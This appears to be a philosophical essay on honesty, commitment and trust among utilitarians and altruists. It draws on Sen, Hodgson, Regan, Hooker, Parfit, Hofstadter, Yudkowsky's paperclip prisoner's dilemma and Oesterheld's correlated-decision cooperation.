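A woman whose discomfort about lying always exceeds what she would gain from it behaves like one who follows a rule against lying. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argues that such people can still differ in an important way. Peter and Schmid (2005), introducing a *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe his argument as distinguishing the motives of narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment.

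Sympathy, in Sen's sense, means that other people's welfare affects one's own. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes a man ill, sympathy gives him a reason to stop it, because he will feel better when it stops. If the news doesn't make him feel worse off, but he thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, his motive is commitment. Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in one respect, since the person acting also benefits. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an act that leaves him worse off than another he could have chosen.

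Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. The reply would be correct if the first boy had wanted the small apple, or had wanted his friend to enjoy the large one. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it out of politeness.

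The same distinction applies to the die roll. Suppose two women have each rolled a four and report it truthfully, one because lying would make her feel guilty and the other because she thinks she ought to tell the truth. Someone then offers them a free pill that removes all guilt about lying for an hour. The first woman should take it, because she could then claim 5 francs instead of 4 without feeling guilty. The second would probably refuse, because the pill wouldn't make lying acceptable. None of the experiments included such an offer, and without it the two women make identical reports, so we can't tell from the results how much of the observed honesty is commitment.

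Sen concludes in *Rational Fools* that a single ranking of outcomes is too simple to describe a person. He proposes "metarankings", which rank possible preference rankings. A man may prefer cheating to honesty and also wish that he preferred honesty. One ranking describes what he wants, another what would be good for him, and a third what he thinks morality requires, and his metaranking puts these in order.

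### The reply that choices reveal preferences

Defenders of revealed preference don't think Sen's distinction is a problem for the theory of choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore regards a utility function as a summary of consistent choices, and thinks it is a mistake to say someone chose an outcome *because* it had a higher utility. On this view, if a woman rolls a four and reports it honestly, then honest reporting had the higher utility for her, whether her motive was guilt, duty or fear of God.

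This reply has more content than it may seem to, because a person's choices, taken together, can contradict it. Someone who sometimes reports a four honestly and sometimes lies about it in exactly the same circumstances may have no consistent ranking. The reply also answers a bad objection to game theory, since the die-roll experiments refute only the claim that people maximise money, not the broader claim that they maximise something.

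The experiments show that an economist must decide what counts as an outcome before choices can reveal a ranking. The Zurich students could all leave with anything from 0 to 5 francs. Most took 5 when they could simply pick an amount, but many took less when they had to report a die roll. No ranking of amounts of money fits both results. The economist has to treat "5 francs after an honest report" and "5 francs after a lie" as different outcomes because people seem to care about the difference. This relies on some idea of people's motives as well as on their choices.

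Sen objects that this approach can turn into "definitional egoism", on which even a man who ruins himself to keep a promise has pursued his own interests. Binmore can answer that his utility numbers don't measure anybody's welfare. That is consistent, but then showing that an act maximised utility doesn't show that it was good for the person. Sen makes the same point when he complains that economists use one ranking to represent four things that only "a bit of a fool" would never distinguish: a person's interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual choices.

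Consistency alone also doesn't make an act rational. According to a review of Sen's work in The New York Review of Books, many economists define a rational person only as one who chooses consistently. Sen's counterexample is a man who consistently does the opposite of what would help him achieve his goals.

### Writing a rule as a ranking

Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore use a similar method on moral theories. They have argued that almost any moral rule can be rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best available outcome, a procedure known as *consequentialising*. To consequentialise a rule against lying, one counts the lie itself as part of the outcome. One then ranks every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which she doesn't, so an agent who always aims for the highest-ranked outcome will never lie.

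The ranking has to be specific to each agent and moment. It must put *her* lying *now* at the bottom, because a ranking that only counted lies would place lying once to prevent several above not lying. Campbell Brown has pointed out that the method also can't reproduce a theory on which a person sometimes has no permissible option, because one of her options will always be at least as good as the others.

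Portmore sees an advantage in this. Many people find it hard to understand how doing what is best could be wrong, and a consequentialised rule never requires anyone to do less than the best. But when most people talk about what is "best", they are probably thinking of happiness, health, or some other good that everyone has reason to want, and a ranking built to match a rule may have nothing to do with these. *Sen and consequentialism* similarly argues that the case for judging acts by outcomes is stronger when it starts from a specific idea of value than when "good" just means whatever people have reason to promote.

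An absolute ranking also causes problems when there is risk. If no amount of money could outweigh a lie, and the agent maximises expected utility, then no amount could outweigh a tiny chance of one. She would have to refuse a job that paid a million euros if it carried a one-in-a-billion risk that she would someday be tempted into lying. Most people who think lying is always wrong would take the job and resolve not to lie. They see the rule as a limit on how they may act, and don't feel obliged to sacrifice everything else to minimise the probability of breaking it.

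A more basic problem is that the method works for nearly any rule, including pointless ones. A participant in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues who ranked waiting for the green light above everything else would maximise her utility by waiting, but this doesn't show whether there was any good reason to wait. Sen later made a similar point about constraints that people impose on themselves. A person who refuses to lie may choose exactly as if she preferred the resulting outcome, although she doesn't desire it in any ordinary sense. The ranking then describes the effects of her rule, and any justification for the rule must come from elsewhere.

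If the preference for honesty comes first, however, it gives someone an instrumental justification for telling the truth, just as wanting to be fit gives someone a reason to exercise. But this justification is only as strong as the preference. Hume's knave doesn't have it, and the woman who dislikes lying as much as losing 2 francs no longer has it when a lie would gain her more than that. People who enjoy lying can use the same kind of justification. A man who rolls a five will claim 4 francs if any successful lie gives him pleasure worth 2 francs to him, since 4 + 2 is more than 5, and he is as justified by his own utility function as the honest woman is by hers.

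## A society of utilitarians: can people with one shared goal trust each other's word?

A person who merely prefers honesty will still lie if the gain is large enough. This problem might seem to disappear if nobody had separate interests. Suppose the bicycle seller, the buyer and everyone they know are act-utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. They all rank outcomes in the same order. The seller doesn't want to gain €150 at the buyer's expense, and if a nurse needed the bicycle far more than the buyer did, the buyer would want her to have it.

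In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that utilitarians could not rely on each other's word, even if they were all perfectly rational, never miscalculated, and knew this about each other. He thought they would do worse than people who followed ordinary moral rules.

### Hodgson's circle

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* sets out the argument in eleven steps, but a small example shows most of it. Ben wants to catch the last train, which leaves from either the north station or the south station, and Ann knows which. Both of them value the outcome at 10 if he goes to the right station and 0 if he doesn't.

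Suppose Ben believes Ann with probability *q* and otherwise assumes the opposite of what she says. Telling the truth then has an expected utility of 10q and lying has 10(1 − q), so telling the truth is better only if *q* is above one half. If Ann tells the truth with probability *t*, Ben expects 10t from believing her and 10(1 − t) from assuming the opposite, so he should believe her only if *t* is above one half. Each of them therefore needs to know what the other will do before making a choice.

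Most people never notice this circle because they think they should tell the truth whatever the listener expects, and listeners know this. Ann, who has no such rule, tells the truth when it will do more good than a lie. That depends on whether Ben will believe her, and he has no reason to believe her unless he already expects her to tell the truth.

They could easily end up not communicating at all. If Ben ignores Ann and tosses a coin, he reaches the right station half the time, so telling him the truth and lying to him are each worth 5. If Ann then names a station at random, Ben loses nothing by ignoring her. Ben misses half his trains, but neither of them can do more good by changing their behaviour alone.

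Promises have the same problem. If Ann promises to meet Ben at a café, going there does some good only if he turns up, and he will turn up only if he expects her to. Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, extends the argument to every act whose value depends partly on whether someone else expects it.

Even if Hodgson is right, act-utilitarianism could still be true. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, his argument may show only that people shouldn't always live by the theory. The philosopher Samuel Fullhart argues that a theory can defeat its own aims and still be consistent and able to guide action. But if Hodgson is right, a shared altruistic utility function is not enough to make people trustworthy.

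### Singer's replies

Peter Singer answered Hodgson in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), arguing in part that a perfect act-utilitarian would hardly ever have a reason to lie. A counterexample from MIT OpenCourseWare is that she might tell a friend that an ugly hat looks lovely. Even utilitarians need some ordinary likes and dislikes, or there would be no welfare for them to promote, and these make kind lies possible. Singer's reply also doesn't remove the circularity, because having no reason to lie doesn't give Ann a reason to tell the truth.

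Singer's better reply is that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose a visitor must choose among ten buses and has an even chance of believing what Ann tells him. If she names the right bus, he has a 50 percent chance of getting home. If she names a wrong one, he gets home only if he disbelieves her and then picks the right bus from the other nine, a chance of about 6 percent. Telling the truth is therefore much better, but the advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, as with Ben's train.

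*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) questions whether the chance is even. Singer assumes that the visitor will treat Ann's statement as either true or false, but the visitor might ignore it. He then has a 10 percent chance of finding the right bus whatever she says.

J. L. Mackie, another defender of act-utilitarianism, tried to close this gap with an example. Two people are about to collide on a pavement, and one calls out "Go to your left!" The other knows that they both want to avoid a collision, so Mackie thinks he will follow the instruction. Regan replies that the man shouting might just be enjoying the sensation in his throat. That would be a silly guess among people who already talk to each other, but if speech had never conveyed anything, it would be more plausible than guessing that he was giving directions.

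Singer's and Mackie's arguments require only that people start with a slight tendency to believe each other. If *q* is 0.51, telling the truth is already Ann's better option, and once Ben works this out he has every reason to believe her. Regan accepts that such arguments refute Hodgson's claim that act-utilitarians could never use agreements. But he denies that they show act-utilitarians will always succeed in using them, because nothing in act-utilitarianism guarantees even that slight tendency.

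Singer suggests that "I promise to come" could mean roughly "I now believe that coming will be best, taking your expectations into account, so I predict that I'll come." Such a forecast would be useful if the listener believed it. But an ordinary promise also assures him that the speaker won't reconsider whenever something slightly better turns up. A forecast gives him less to base plans on, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

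### How a convention breaks the circle

David Lewis took a different approach in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972), objecting that Hodgson lets his utilitarians reason only from the facts stated in the example (abstract on PhilArchive). Ann and Ben might also know that people in their town usually tell the truth about trains.

If nine out of ten such answers have been true, believing Ann is worth 9 to Ben, compared with 5 for ignoring her. Ann knows this, so she expects him to believe her, and telling him the truth does the most good. Her true answer also strengthens the convention a little. Neither needs a rule against lying, because each does what has the best expected consequences.

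In Lewis's wider theory of convention, a solution that worked before gives people a reason to expect others to repeat it, even if they first reached it by luck. Piper objects that this assumes what Hodgson questions. She argues that no precedent for telling the truth could have formed if everyone had always known that maximising utility was the only rule. Lewis and the philosopher Allan Gibbard presuppose that agreements already work when they imagine two people counting on an agreement to play tennis. Piper thinks a refutation of Hodgson would have to show that an ideal utilitarian society could establish such practices.

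Her objection does not affect utilitarians who grew up among truthful people, as all actual utilitarians presumably did. They can keep a convention going without knowing how it began. But the objection raises the question of whether act-utilitarians could create one from nothing.

Singer thinks utilitarians could trust each other's word, because each truthful statement would help to build a valuable practice. Hodgson answers, in a passage quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, that this would be "a partial rejection" of act-utilitarianism, because people would be training themselves to act in ways they knew the theory did not justify.

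This is a good answer if telling the truth does less good than the alternative, but for Ann it need not. While Ben ignores her, the truth and a lie are both worth 5, so she can tell him the truth every evening at no cost. If he compares her answers with the actual departures for a month, he will see that they are accurate, whatever her reasons for giving them. He then does better by believing her, which gives her a reason to go on telling the truth. Act-utilitarianism permits her to start this process, and recommends it if there is any chance that Ben will notice. (A month of consistent lies would inform him just as well about two stations, but not about ten buses.)

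Hodgson might reply that Ben already knows what kind of person Ann is, so her record should not change what he expects. He argues this way about punishment. Everyone knows that Rex, a dictator, is an act-utilitarian who punishes people only to deter later crimes. If everyone also knows which opportunity for crime will be the last, Rex won't punish a crime committed then, because there are no later crimes to deter. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier opportunity, as it did for the people who knew they would never have more than a million dealings, so Rex never punishes anyone.

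Regan points out that this argument tacitly assumes nothing Rex does can change what people expect him to do. If that were true, punishment would cause suffering for no benefit, and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. Otherwise, punishing an early crime may deter later ones. The same reasoning suggests that a long record of accurate answers could change Ben's expectations, if they can change at all.

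Conventions among strangers are harder to start. Regan notes that where people generally ignore agreements, one person who keeps hers hardly affects what others expect, so act-utilitarianism may not require her to keep it. Norbert Hoerster suggested considering all of a person's agreements together, since others will notice someone who keeps them all. But he concedes that this would create a practice of keeping agreements only among people who know each other well. Act-utilitarians could probably build trust among friends this way, but it is less clear how that trust would extend to a stranger buying a bicycle.

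### Two people who do right and still miss the best result

Regan's best-known example does not involve speech. Two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button and must decide whether to push it. Neither can influence the other. They value the outcomes equally, so one number is enough for each:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

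Under act-utilitarianism, Whiff should do whatever Poof does. If Poof pushes, Whiff produces 10 by pushing and 0 by not pushing. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff produces 0 by pushing and 6 by not pushing. Likewise, Poof should do whatever Whiff does.

Now suppose neither pushes. Each did the best he could given what the other did, so both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but the result is 6 when they could have had 10. Regan calls the theory *indeterminate* in such cases, because everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and some ways are worse than others.

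This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because Whiff would want to push if Poof did. Universal act-utilitarianism is always compatible with the best joint result, but Regan objects that it does not guarantee that result.

It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Mackie says something similar, arguing that rational people on the same side will aim for the best combination of acts. Regan agrees that both should push, but denies that act-utilitarianism requires it. Under act-utilitarianism, each person should do what is best given what the other actually does, so if Poof misses the obvious answer and doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't push either.

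Another response is that Whiff, not knowing what Poof will do, should treat both possibilities as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. Regan is asking what would in fact be best, so he does not think Whiff's ignorance settles it. He also shows that the method works here only by luck. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes. At even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't, and they get 5 when they could have had 10.

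Whiff and Poof might also meet beforehand and promise each other that they will push. But if Poof is going to break the promise, Whiff does more good by breaking it too, so both can break it and still satisfy act-utilitarianism. The promise helps only if it changes what they expect or do, which depends on whether people in their society generally keep promises.

Regan adapts an example from Gerald Barnes in which the stakes are much higher than in the button case. A tyrant rules 1,000 people. He will fall if at least 500 rise up at once, but he will execute the rebels if fewer do, and his police kill anyone who tries to organise a revolt. If nobody rebels, no individual could have done better by rebelling alone, so everyone has satisfied act-utilitarianism. Jan Narveson proposed that somebody should start the revolt by running through the streets with a gun. Regan points out that this works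 only if others will follow.

*Doing Our Best* (Hayward, 2023) begins with the thought that a utilitarian altruist might seem obliged to give to charity instead of trying to change society, because political reform depends on the cooperation of many other people. Hayward wants an account of utilitarian reasons that does not separate personal morality from political reform in this way.

### Regan's remedy

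In Regan's alternative, *cooperative utilitarianism*, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. He then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave.

If Whiff finds that Poof is willing, the group consists of both of them, its best plan is for both to push, and they get 10. If Poof is stubborn and will not push whatever happens, Whiff is a group of one. His best plan is not to push, which yields 6. A simple rule of always pushing would give 10 in the first case but 0 in the second:

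| What Whiff follows | Poof follows it too | Poof will never push |
|---|---|---|
| Act-utilitarianism | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| "Always push" | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperative utilitarianism | 10 | 6 |

Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best results they can, given what everyone else does. He argues that a theory cannot be adaptable if it only tells people which acts to choose. Cooperative utilitarians must also follow a procedure, because they have to look for partners before choosing an act.

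The same procedure would help Ann and Ben. If they recognise each other as cooperators, they can see that a plan in which she tells the truth and he believes her is worth 10, compared with 5 if he ignores her. With two stations, a plan in which she says the opposite of the truth and he reverses it would also be worth 10, so they still need a way to choose between the two plans. Their existing language would easily provide one.

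Identifying the cooperators may be circular. Whiff counts as a cooperator only if he has identified the other cooperators, and Poof counts as one only if he has identified Whiff. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar procedure, and Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had much the same problem when each waited to see whether the other would cooperate. Regan thinks the circularity is harmless and spends two of his hardest chapters trying to prove it.

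Cooperative utilitarians have one advantage over Gauthier's bargainers. A bargainer who plans to cheat gains by pretending to be trustworthy, but Poof has no reason to deceive Whiff when they both want the outcome worth 10. Their only obstacles are ignorance and confusion. This advantage depends on their shared goal, and two altruists devoted to different causes might each gain by misleading the other.

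In practice, people usually find out who is willing to cooperate by asking, which helps only if they can believe the answers. Cooperative utilitarianism therefore works best where people already have a convention of telling the truth or can observe each other's conduct. The search for partners also takes time and may have other drawbacks. Regan's definition of adaptability leaves out the consequences of the procedure itself, although he argues that this weakens his case only slightly.

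### Following the best rules

Another remedy is *rule-consequentialism*, which holds that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. These rules would almost certainly require people to be truthful and keep their promises, with some exceptions. Ann would tell Ben the truth because the rule required it, and Ben would believe her because he knew she followed the rule.

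Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, makes the classic objection. Suppose following a rule has the best results in 99 percent of cases, but someone knows she is in one of the exceptions. If breaking the rule would prevent avoidable misery, Smart calls obeying it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He compares her to a sailor whose almanac is right 99 percent of the time, and who would be foolish to trust it over a direct calculation of the ship's position that he was sure was correct.

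Smart thinks an act-utilitarian should sometimes rely on ordinary moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Someone who sees a man drowning has no time to calculate, and someone considering a divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children.

This concession covers many cases. Suppose breaking a promise would be best in 10 of 1,000 situations. A woman recognises all 10, but she also wrongly sees an exception in 5 percent of the other 990, which is about 50 more. Only about one in six of her apparent exceptions is real, so she should usually keep her promise even when her calculation favours breaking it. But if she can be certain that a particular exception is real, this argument no longer answers Smart's objection.

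Smart gives an example in which the benefit of breaking a promise seems clear. A man dying on a desert island makes a friend promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, the friend sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's trust. Smart thinks the friend should give the money to the hospital, although he admits he would probably keep the promise himself. He also thinks it would be rational for others to condemn the friend if they found out.

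The dying man is evidently not a utilitarian, since a utilitarian would have chosen the hospital himself. A rule-consequentialist can answer that if everyone accepted a rule allowing people to break secret promises to the dying, the dying would know that such promises were worthless. Smart would reply that one secret breach doesn't make everyone accept that rule, and that he is judging only what this act will actually cause.

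### Whether the best rules collapse into act-utilitarianism

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that some versions of rule-utilitarianism end up requiring the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Suppose the rule is to keep promises, and in some situation breaking one would do more good. A rule with an exception for that situation would seem to have better consequences than the original. Adding an exception for every such situation produces a rule to keep promises except when breaking them would do more good, which is what act-utilitarians already believe.

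Regan rejects a closely related argument of Lyons's. The button case shows that adding an exception does not always improve a rule. If Whiff and Poof both follow the rule "push", they get 10. Adding the exception "unless the other person doesn't push" would avoid the 0 that results when only one of them pushes. But if neither pushes, both have followed the amended rule, and they get 6. The exception helps a person whose partner breaks the rule, but it removes the guarantee that two people who follow the rule will get 10. Regan finds that standard forms of rule-utilitarianism lose this guarantee for much the same reason, because they try to allow for other people's failure to follow the rules.

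Brad Hooker replies in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that the drawbacks of complicated rules are among their consequences. He compares sets of rules by what would happen if the great majority of each new generation came to accept them, and he counts the burden of teaching them. Long lists of exceptions are hard to learn and easy to misapply. They also reduce trust, because a buyer who knows that a seller's rule has fifty exceptions cannot tell whether the seller will later think one of them applies.

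Suppose a simple rule about promises would produce 100 units of welfare, and teaching it would use up 10, leaving 90. A rule with fifty exceptions might produce 104 if everyone applied it perfectly. But if teaching it used up 25, and mistakes and mistrust took away another 15, that would leave only 64. Hooker's best set of rules is therefore fairly simple, although it includes a rule that lets people break the others when necessary to prevent a disaster.

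This is a strong reply for human beings, but Hooker's case for simple rules depends largely on human limitations. It is weaker for Hodgson's perfect utilitarians, who could learn a thousand exceptions without effort and would never misapply them. Trust might still suffer somewhat, since a listener may not know the facts that make an exception apply.

Hooker also responds to the charge of rule worship. He argues that rule-consequentialism fits our considered moral beliefs, including the belief that promises matter, and gives them a common explanation. He does not derive the theory from a general duty to do as much good as possible, which would make it odd to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Someone who accepts the theory on Hooker's grounds can therefore keep the promise to the dying man without being inconsistent.

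But someone whose utility function contains only total welfare still has no instrumental justification for following the rule when she is certain that breaking it will do more good. At most, she has one for becoming a person who follows it without checking whether breaking it would be better. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of parents who love their children and therefore sometimes give them a small benefit when a stranger could have had a much larger one. An act-utilitarian must call that choice wrong, but she can also think the world would be much worse if parents didn't love their children. If she trains herself to keep promises for a similar reason, other people will be able to rely on her, but she will sometimes keep a promise when breaking it would do more good.

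## Two altruists with different causes: the prisoner's dilemma without selfishness

Act-utilitarians may find it hard to trust each other's word, but they have no reason to betray each other, because they all want the same outcomes. Real altruists often want different outcomes. One may work to reduce animal suffering and another to teach children to read, and each may think the other's work matters much less than her own. Neither is selfish, but they can still face a prisoner's dilemma.

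### How much altruism removes the dilemma

With the payoffs used earlier, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose Row also cares about Column, and her utility is

U = Row's payoff + a × Column's payoff

The weight *a* is 0 if she is completely selfish and 1 if she cares about Column as much as about herself. If Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate when *a* is above 2/3. If Column defects, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so she should cooperate when *a* is above 1/4. So if *a* is above 2/3, she does better by cooperating whatever Column does. If Column also gives her payoff a weight above 2/3, both cooperate and there is no dilemma.

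Strangely, a moderate altruist does better by defecting against a partner she expects to cooperate and cooperating with one she expects to defect. At a weight of 0.5, Row gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 4.5 by cooperating with him, but against a defector she gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting.

Parfit notes that a version of the dilemma can return among "pure altruists", who give their own interests no weight. He distinguishes pure altruism from "sufficient altruism", which at its limit is an equal concern for everyone, including oneself. Suppose two friends have €30 each, and each cares only about how much the other has. Either can send the other the whole €30, but the bank keeps €20 of every transfer. Sending the money makes the other friend €10 richer whatever that friend does, so both send it and each ends up with €10. If neither had sent anything, each would still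 have €30. Neither friend is selfish, but their goals differ because each wants a different person to be rich.

### Animals and children

Suppose Mira cares only about sparing animals from factory farms, and Tomas cares only about teaching children to read. A donor has left them a fund to share, and each has promised to draw no more than half. Either could draw nearly all of it before the other noticed. If both try, the bank will freeze the account and legal fees will use up most of the money.

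| | Tomas takes half | Tomas takes all he can |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira takes half** | 3,000 animals, 3,000 children | 0 animals, 5,000 children |
| **Mira takes all she can** | 5,000 animals, 0 children | 1,000 animals, 1,000 children |

Neither will keep any of the money. But Mira spares more animals by taking all she can, whatever Tomas does, and Tomas teaches more children by taking all he can, whatever Mira does. As a result, they spare 1,000 animals and teach 1,000 children, when they could have spared 3,000 animals and taught 3,000 children.

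The earlier formula still works if *a* is the value Mira places on teaching one child, compared with sparing one animal. If *a* were above 2/3, she would take only her half. But for her it is 0, and being more generous towards Tomas would barely change this. She may like him enough to lend him her car or sit with him in hospital, but he wants nothing from the fund for himself, and his disappointment matters little compared with 2,000 animals. Altruism removes the ordinary dilemma because the other player is pursuing his own welfare, which an altruist also cares about to some degree, but it doesn't make people adopt each other's causes.

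Parfit explained in general terms why different aims cause this trouble and a common aim does not. In a definition quoted by the philosopher Robert Adams (1989), he calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when everyone follows it successfully, they cause the aims it gives each of them to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The self-interest theory is self-defeating in this sense in the prisoner's dilemma. It gives each player a different aim, that her own life go well, and two players who follow it get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

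A theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot fail in this way. If everyone acts in the combination that best achieves the shared aim, nobody could do better by acting differently, so everyone is successfully following the theory. It therefore can't be certain that following the theory makes things worse. Regan's Whiff and Poof may get only 6 when both follow act-utilitarianism, but they may also get 10.

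Many moral views give people different aims. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argues that ordinary morality can defeat itself because it gives people special duties to particular others, such as their own children. Suppose two parents can each spare either their own child one week of illness or the other's child two weeks. Each does more for their own child by helping that child, whatever the other parent does. But if both help their own child, each child is spared one week, whereas each would have been spared two if both had helped the other's child.

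Mira's view differs from the parents' because she thinks everyone, including Tomas, should help animals. If everyone agreed with her, there would be no conflict, so her view passes Parfit's test. Tomas's view passes too. They do badly because they hold different views, and the test only covers cases where everyone follows the same one. This makes Mira hard to argue with. She can answer that her view fails only because Tomas doesn't follow it, whereas the parents' morality fails on its own terms even when everybody follows it.

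Parfit also lists four changes in people's motives that could solve such dilemmas. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to benefit from others' efforts without contributing, more altruistic, or Kantian, in the sense of doing only what they could rationally want everyone to do. More concern for each other's welfare won't help Mira and Tomas, but the other three changes don't depend on a shared aim. If both were trustworthy, each could promise to take half on condition that the other promised too. If both were Kantian, neither would take all they could, because neither could rationally want both to do so. Mira might reply that she could want everyone to take money whenever it will be spent on animals, but Tomas could say the same about children, and neither would accept the other's rule.

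### Lives and paperclips

Many readers will still feel that Mira should share the money, because teaching children is obviously worthwhile. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a case where the other side's goal lacks that appeal. He thinks the usual story about prisoners is misleading because it asks people to pretend to be selfish. Most people have some sympathy and sense of fairness, so they don't really want to go free while their partner serves a long sentence.

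In Yudkowsky's version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a *paperclip maximiser* from another dimension, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its own universe, and which can make them from substance S. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Just before contact ends, each can seize an extra share of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it.

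| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximiser does, a billion more people die if the humans cooperate, and two more paperclips are made. By the earlier formula, cooperating is worthwhile only if the humans value one paperclip at more than half a billion lives. The maximiser feels no pain, pleasure or sense of betrayal, so cheating it doesn't hurt anyone in the ordinary sense. Defecting here looks more like a duty than a temptation, since a negotiator who cooperated would have to tell the families of a billion people that she let them die to be fair to the maximiser.

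But the humans do better if both sides cooperate. Their cooperation means saving one billion fewer people, while the maximiser's cooperation saves two billion more, so joint cooperation saves a billion more people than joint defection. The maximiser likewise gives up one paperclip and gains two. The humans' reason for defecting, that it saves lives, is therefore an equally strong reason to want an arrangement in which neither side defects.

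One commenter who taught game theory gave the standard reply that the payoffs already include any sympathy. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that telling students this works about as well as telling a jury to ignore what it already knows. His example is useful for this reason, but it is extreme, since people who disagree about politics or charity can usually see some value in what the other side wants. When another commenter concluded that humans should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would.

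### Cooperating because the other side reasons alike

One argument for cooperating in such a case does not appeal to sympathy or fairness. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) developed it in *Scientific American*. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. That one choice would count in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen, and each friend was to try to get as much money as possible. In each game, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors would get $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

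Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the matter, it must settle it the same way for everyone. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39, although neither influences the other. A rational player therefore knows that the other rational players will reach the same answer she does. Either all cooperate and she gets $57, or all defect and she gets $19, so she should cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. It requires the players to be rational, to rely on each other's rationality, to rely on each other's relying on it, and so on.

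Hofstadter's experiment showed that even intelligent people with a friend in common don't reliably reason alike. Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six hadn't used his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. Even if his friends had failed to see the right answer, as Hofstadter could say, a player would still have to decide what to do among such people.

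Hofstadter's players each wanted money for themselves, so his argument never required shared goals. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends it to agents with different values, including ones who live too far apart to interact. He describes someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or do something worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about art, science and happiness. Somewhere else, an art lover in a world already full of interesting things could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little. If the two think alike, one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

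How much evidence an agent needs depends on what it gives up by cooperating and what it gains if the other side cooperates. If the suffering reducer gives up 1 and would value the art lover's help at 100, she should help as long as this raises the probability of the art lover's helping by more than one percentage point. In the paperclip case, humans give up one billion lives by cooperating and gain two billion if the maximiser cooperates, so their cooperation must raise the probability of the maximiser's cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. A weak similarity between the agents might therefore be enough when each can help the other while giving up very little, but the paperclip case requires a strong one.

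Agents with such different goals may not reason alike, since human minds come from evolution and upbringing and a paperclip maximiser's would not. They could still use the same method of choosing, much as two chess players can want opposite results and calculate in the same way. But this shows only that similarity is possible, and the humans need to know that it is likely. Oesterheld accepts that the correlation weakens as agents and their circumstances become less alike. He applies the argument to distant worlds partly because he thinks its conditions usually don't hold on Earth, where people have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, lists later work on whether human choices are analogous to those of AI systems, but says the subject is not currently a research priority.

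Oesterheld also shows how easily information can ruin the argument. In one of his examples, a player is about to post her decision to cooperate when a postal worker, who is almost perfect at predicting these games, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now tells her almost nothing new about theirs, so she has no superrational reason to cooperate. (The argument also has no force for people who think that only the effects of a choice matter, though it fits several rival theories, including the policy-based ones that recommend paying Parfit's driver.)

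Mira doesn't have to change her values to cooperate superrationally. She can be certain that animals matter and children don't, and still take only her half because she expects this to spare 3,000 animals instead of 1,000. But her certainty may tempt her to think that cooperation is right in general but her cause is important enough to justify an exception. If Tomas reasons like her, he is making the same exception for the children. If she thinks he doesn't reason like her, she has lost her superrational reason to cooperate.

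### Trading between moral views

Mira and Tomas could also make a bargain and find a way to enforce it. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, points out that people with different moral views can often both gain by exchange, much as two children can gain by swapping lunches. He defines *moral trade* as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

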